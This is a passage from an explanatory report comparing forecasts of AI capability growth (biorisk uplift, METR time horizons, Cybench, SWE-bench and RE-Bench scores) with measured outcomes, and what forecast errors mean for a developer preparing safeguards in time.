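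The experts' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top team. A government that relied on these estimates and on the experts' forecast of when models would match the team would have expected a fivefold increase in risk but prepared for it years too late.

This was a failure of expert judgement more than of trend extrapolation, because the test was new and had no long public series of scores to extrapolate. Even its designers hadn't expected to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Regular testing can correct such misjudgements of what models can already do.

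Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical work, overestimating how much models would help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the mid-2025 randomised laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%, but they still expected models to double the success rate.

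After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. They had expected a large effect, but a single trial with wide error bars led them to agree closely on a small one. If 2026 models give much better laboratory advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, this forecast could be too low.

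### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

METR's series allows a more direct test of extrapolation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later. If the time horizon doubles every D days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is:

**forecast in minutes = 60 × 2^(346/D)**

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of 207 days. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

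| | Time horizon on 5 February 2026 | When the horizon reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a 207-day doubling | 3.2 hours | March 2027 |
| Forecast with an 89-day doubling | 14.8 hours | January 2026 |
| METR's measurement | about 12 hours (interval roughly 5 to 66) | February 2026 |

The older trend's forecast was almost four times too low and fell below METR's interval. It would have put the arrival of a 12-hour horizon 13 months too late. That error alone is longer than the 11 months the hypothetical developer needed to prepare.

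The 89-day trend did much better, but the comparison is unfair because METR had fitted it to models from most of the same period, including Opus 4.5, and published it only a week before Opus 4.6 came out. Only the last ten weeks came after the models used in the fit, and over those weeks the forecasts from both trends fell within the interval. In early 2025, when a forecast would have been useful, METR's headline figure was the long-run trend.

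The March correction does not matter for this comparison, although METR's January figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came before it and the figure for Opus 4.6 came after. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists values for both models from METR data retrieved on 21 March, after the correction. They are 60.4 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 718.8 minutes for Opus 4.6, which imply a doubling time of 97 days.

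That figure is much less precise than it looks. Even if the starting value were exactly right, any doubling time from 57 to 144 days would give a forecast inside the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Those values are 1.3 doublings apart, or about four months at the 89-day pace. The test is good evidence that progress was faster than the old trend, but it can't show whether the doubling time was three months or four.

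Ajeya Cotra sharply raised her forecast for 2026 after one such measurement. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she predicted on 14 January that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. A month later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she guessed over 100 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling about every 107 days, so her forecast had in effect moved from near the old trend to near the new one. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check her guess.

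### The 2026 panel on reliable work

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about METR's 80% time horizon, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

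The best horizon had passed the public's median forecast in less than three weeks. The experts' median could still be right, but only if the best horizon rose by no more than about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months.

The experts' median implies one doubling every 216 days from the start of the survey, which is almost exactly METR's original trend, although METR had published the faster one in January. An 89-day doubling time from the same starting point would have given almost 11 hours by the end of the year. The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but its medians look like forecasts from the previous year's trend.

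The panel's longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. The median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings. The experts expected about that much growth in the last eight months of 2026, but they allowed at least three more years for this increase. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Medians from separate questions needn't form one consistent view, and some experts may have doubted that anyone would measure such tasks reliably.

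Forecasts from AI 2027 went wrong in the other direction. According to the AI Futures Project, a central run of the scenario's model has the 80% horizon reaching about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the horizon would have to double every 45 days. Informed people's forecasts for the same quantity and date therefore differed by a factor of about 35. The group had already written in early 2026 that it expected slower progress than its scenario described.

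### An estimate made before METR's result

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sam Donahue predicted the model's time horizon from its scores on other tests. He combined each model's published benchmark results into one capability score, then fitted a line relating that score to METR's time horizons for the 14 models in his reasoning-era group. The line predicted a 50% horizon of 16.4 hours for Mythos Preview, and a curve fitted to the same models predicted 16.1 hours. When he left out one model at a time and predicted its horizon from the rest, the median error was 9% for the line and 11% for the curve.

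A month later METR reported "at least 16 hours". This is weaker support for Donahue's forecast than it appears, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks and would probably have reported something similar if the true horizon had been 30 or 60 hours. The result counts against his lower estimates, such as the median of 10.5 hours from individual benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the true horizon was closer to 16 hours or to the 27 hours he got by fitting a curve to all 19 models.

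A 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview was also easy to predict without any of the new model's benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 came 61 days earlier and had a horizon of 12 hours. Extrapolating from there gives 14.7 hours if the horizon doubles every 207 days and 19.3 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

Donahue's forecasts for the 80% horizon are a better test, because METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes was well within the range of its task lengths. His three straight-line fits predicted 2.7 or 2.8 hours, about 10–13% too low. Extending the trend from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes would have given only 1.4 to 1.9 hours, so here the benchmark scores did add information. On the same day, the forum commenter mentioned earlier had estimated 11 hours from a single coding benchmark.

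Donahue's other fits make the success less impressive, because his three curves predicted 0.9, 1.4 and 4.3 hours for the same quantity. The line and the curve for reasoning-era models agreed almost perfectly on the 50% horizon, but one predicted an 80% horizon twice as long as the other did. Nobody could have been sure in April which to trust, and Donahue advised treating the 2.7-hour figure as a rough indication. His line also predicted about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, the strongest measured model. That was a quarter below METR's measurement, an error well above the 9% median.

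His method could predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others only after Anthropic had built the model and published those scores. This is useful to a developer that wants a quick estimate before a slow evaluation, but it can't predict when such a model will exist.

### Predicting one skill from general capability

Donahue adapted the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons using about 60% of the models, then tested it on the other 40%. The scores explained 85% of the variation among the held-out models (R² = 0.85). Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median benchmark explained 62%, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average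 would have.

The index also showed the faster pace early. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability was rising steadily at a rate equivalent to time horizons doubling every four to five months, while METR's headline figure was still seven months. A developer watching only the time-horizon chart would have had to wait until January 2026 for METR to confirm the change.

A single capability score doesn't show where each company's models are unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implied, and worse on a test that uses images. If a company's models were unusually good at a dangerous skill, forecasts of that skill based on general capability would consistently be too low for that company.

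Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict agents' scores from release dates alone. They extended the trend in general capability to a given date, measuring capability by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert capability into a benchmark score. They tested the method on 38 older models and six question sets by repeatedly fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

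Their forecasts for January 2026, published the previous February, provide a better check. So does a survey that, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcomes:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Result at the end of 2025 |
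|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues' RE-Bench forecast assumed little effort to get the best from each model, so it was likely to be too low. Their other two forecasts assumed the best available set-up. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model raised the best scores on three of the tests, which made forecasting easier for late respondents.

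The survey's forecasts were very accurate on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their largest error was on Cybench, the test most closely related to a dangerous skill. Respondents expected about half of the progress that occurred, measured by the odds of solving a challenge on a logarithmic scale. Pimpale and colleagues also underestimated progress on Cybench. Epoch AI found that many respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

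The same respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk level to High during 2025, and it did so in July. This doesn't prove them wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But a month after the survey closed, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices, so the outside forecasters seem to have underestimated how close the threshold was.

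None of these methods works well if scores on the available tests have saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, looks for information in how models solve problems they all get right. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how newer models would do on harder problems that the judge never saw. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, a forecast that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones had 5.3 times the squared error of this method. The method worked well for cyber tasks, but its error there was almost four times as large when the judge couldn't see the models' reasoning. Outsiders often can't see that reasoning for closed models.

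Pairwise judging did much worse when companies changed how they trained their models. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple average in four of ten half-year periods. The cyber forecasts begin only in late 2025, so nobody has tested them across such a change.

Pimpale and colleagues also cite David Owen, who in 2024 modeled BIG-Bench scores from training compute. He could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks, the same pattern that Ganguli and colleagues had observed.

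### Direction, pace and date

The forecasters got the direction right on every benchmark in the table, but this was easy because the best score so far can't fall. In the laboratory trial, where a rise wasn't guaranteed, they expected a clear benefit, but the main measure didn't show one.

The forecasts were less accurate about pace, although many were off by no more than a factor of about two. METR's original doubling time was roughly twice the one implied by the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, and the pace AI 2027 predicted was about one and a half times too fast. An error of that size can still determine whether safeguards are ready, as the hypothetical developer's two cases showed.

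Dates were the least reliable, since errors in pace add up over time. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach three high scores:

| Result | Forecast | 95% interval | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | by April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | by July 2026 |
| Expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | by the end of 2025 |

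The first forecast was accurate to within about a month, the second was at least five months late, and the third was about a year late. The RE-Bench comparison is rougher because the result used only five of the seven tasks. All three results probably fell within their intervals, so Pimpale and colleagues were honest about the uncertainty. But the RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, which is too wide to use as a schedule.

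A cautious developer could instead plan for the early end of each interval. In these three cases it would probably have been ready in time if it could prepare fast enough. But the early ends were about 6, 8 and 14 months after the forecasts came out, and the hypothetical developer needed 11 months to prepare. For the first two, it would have had to start before the forecast came out.
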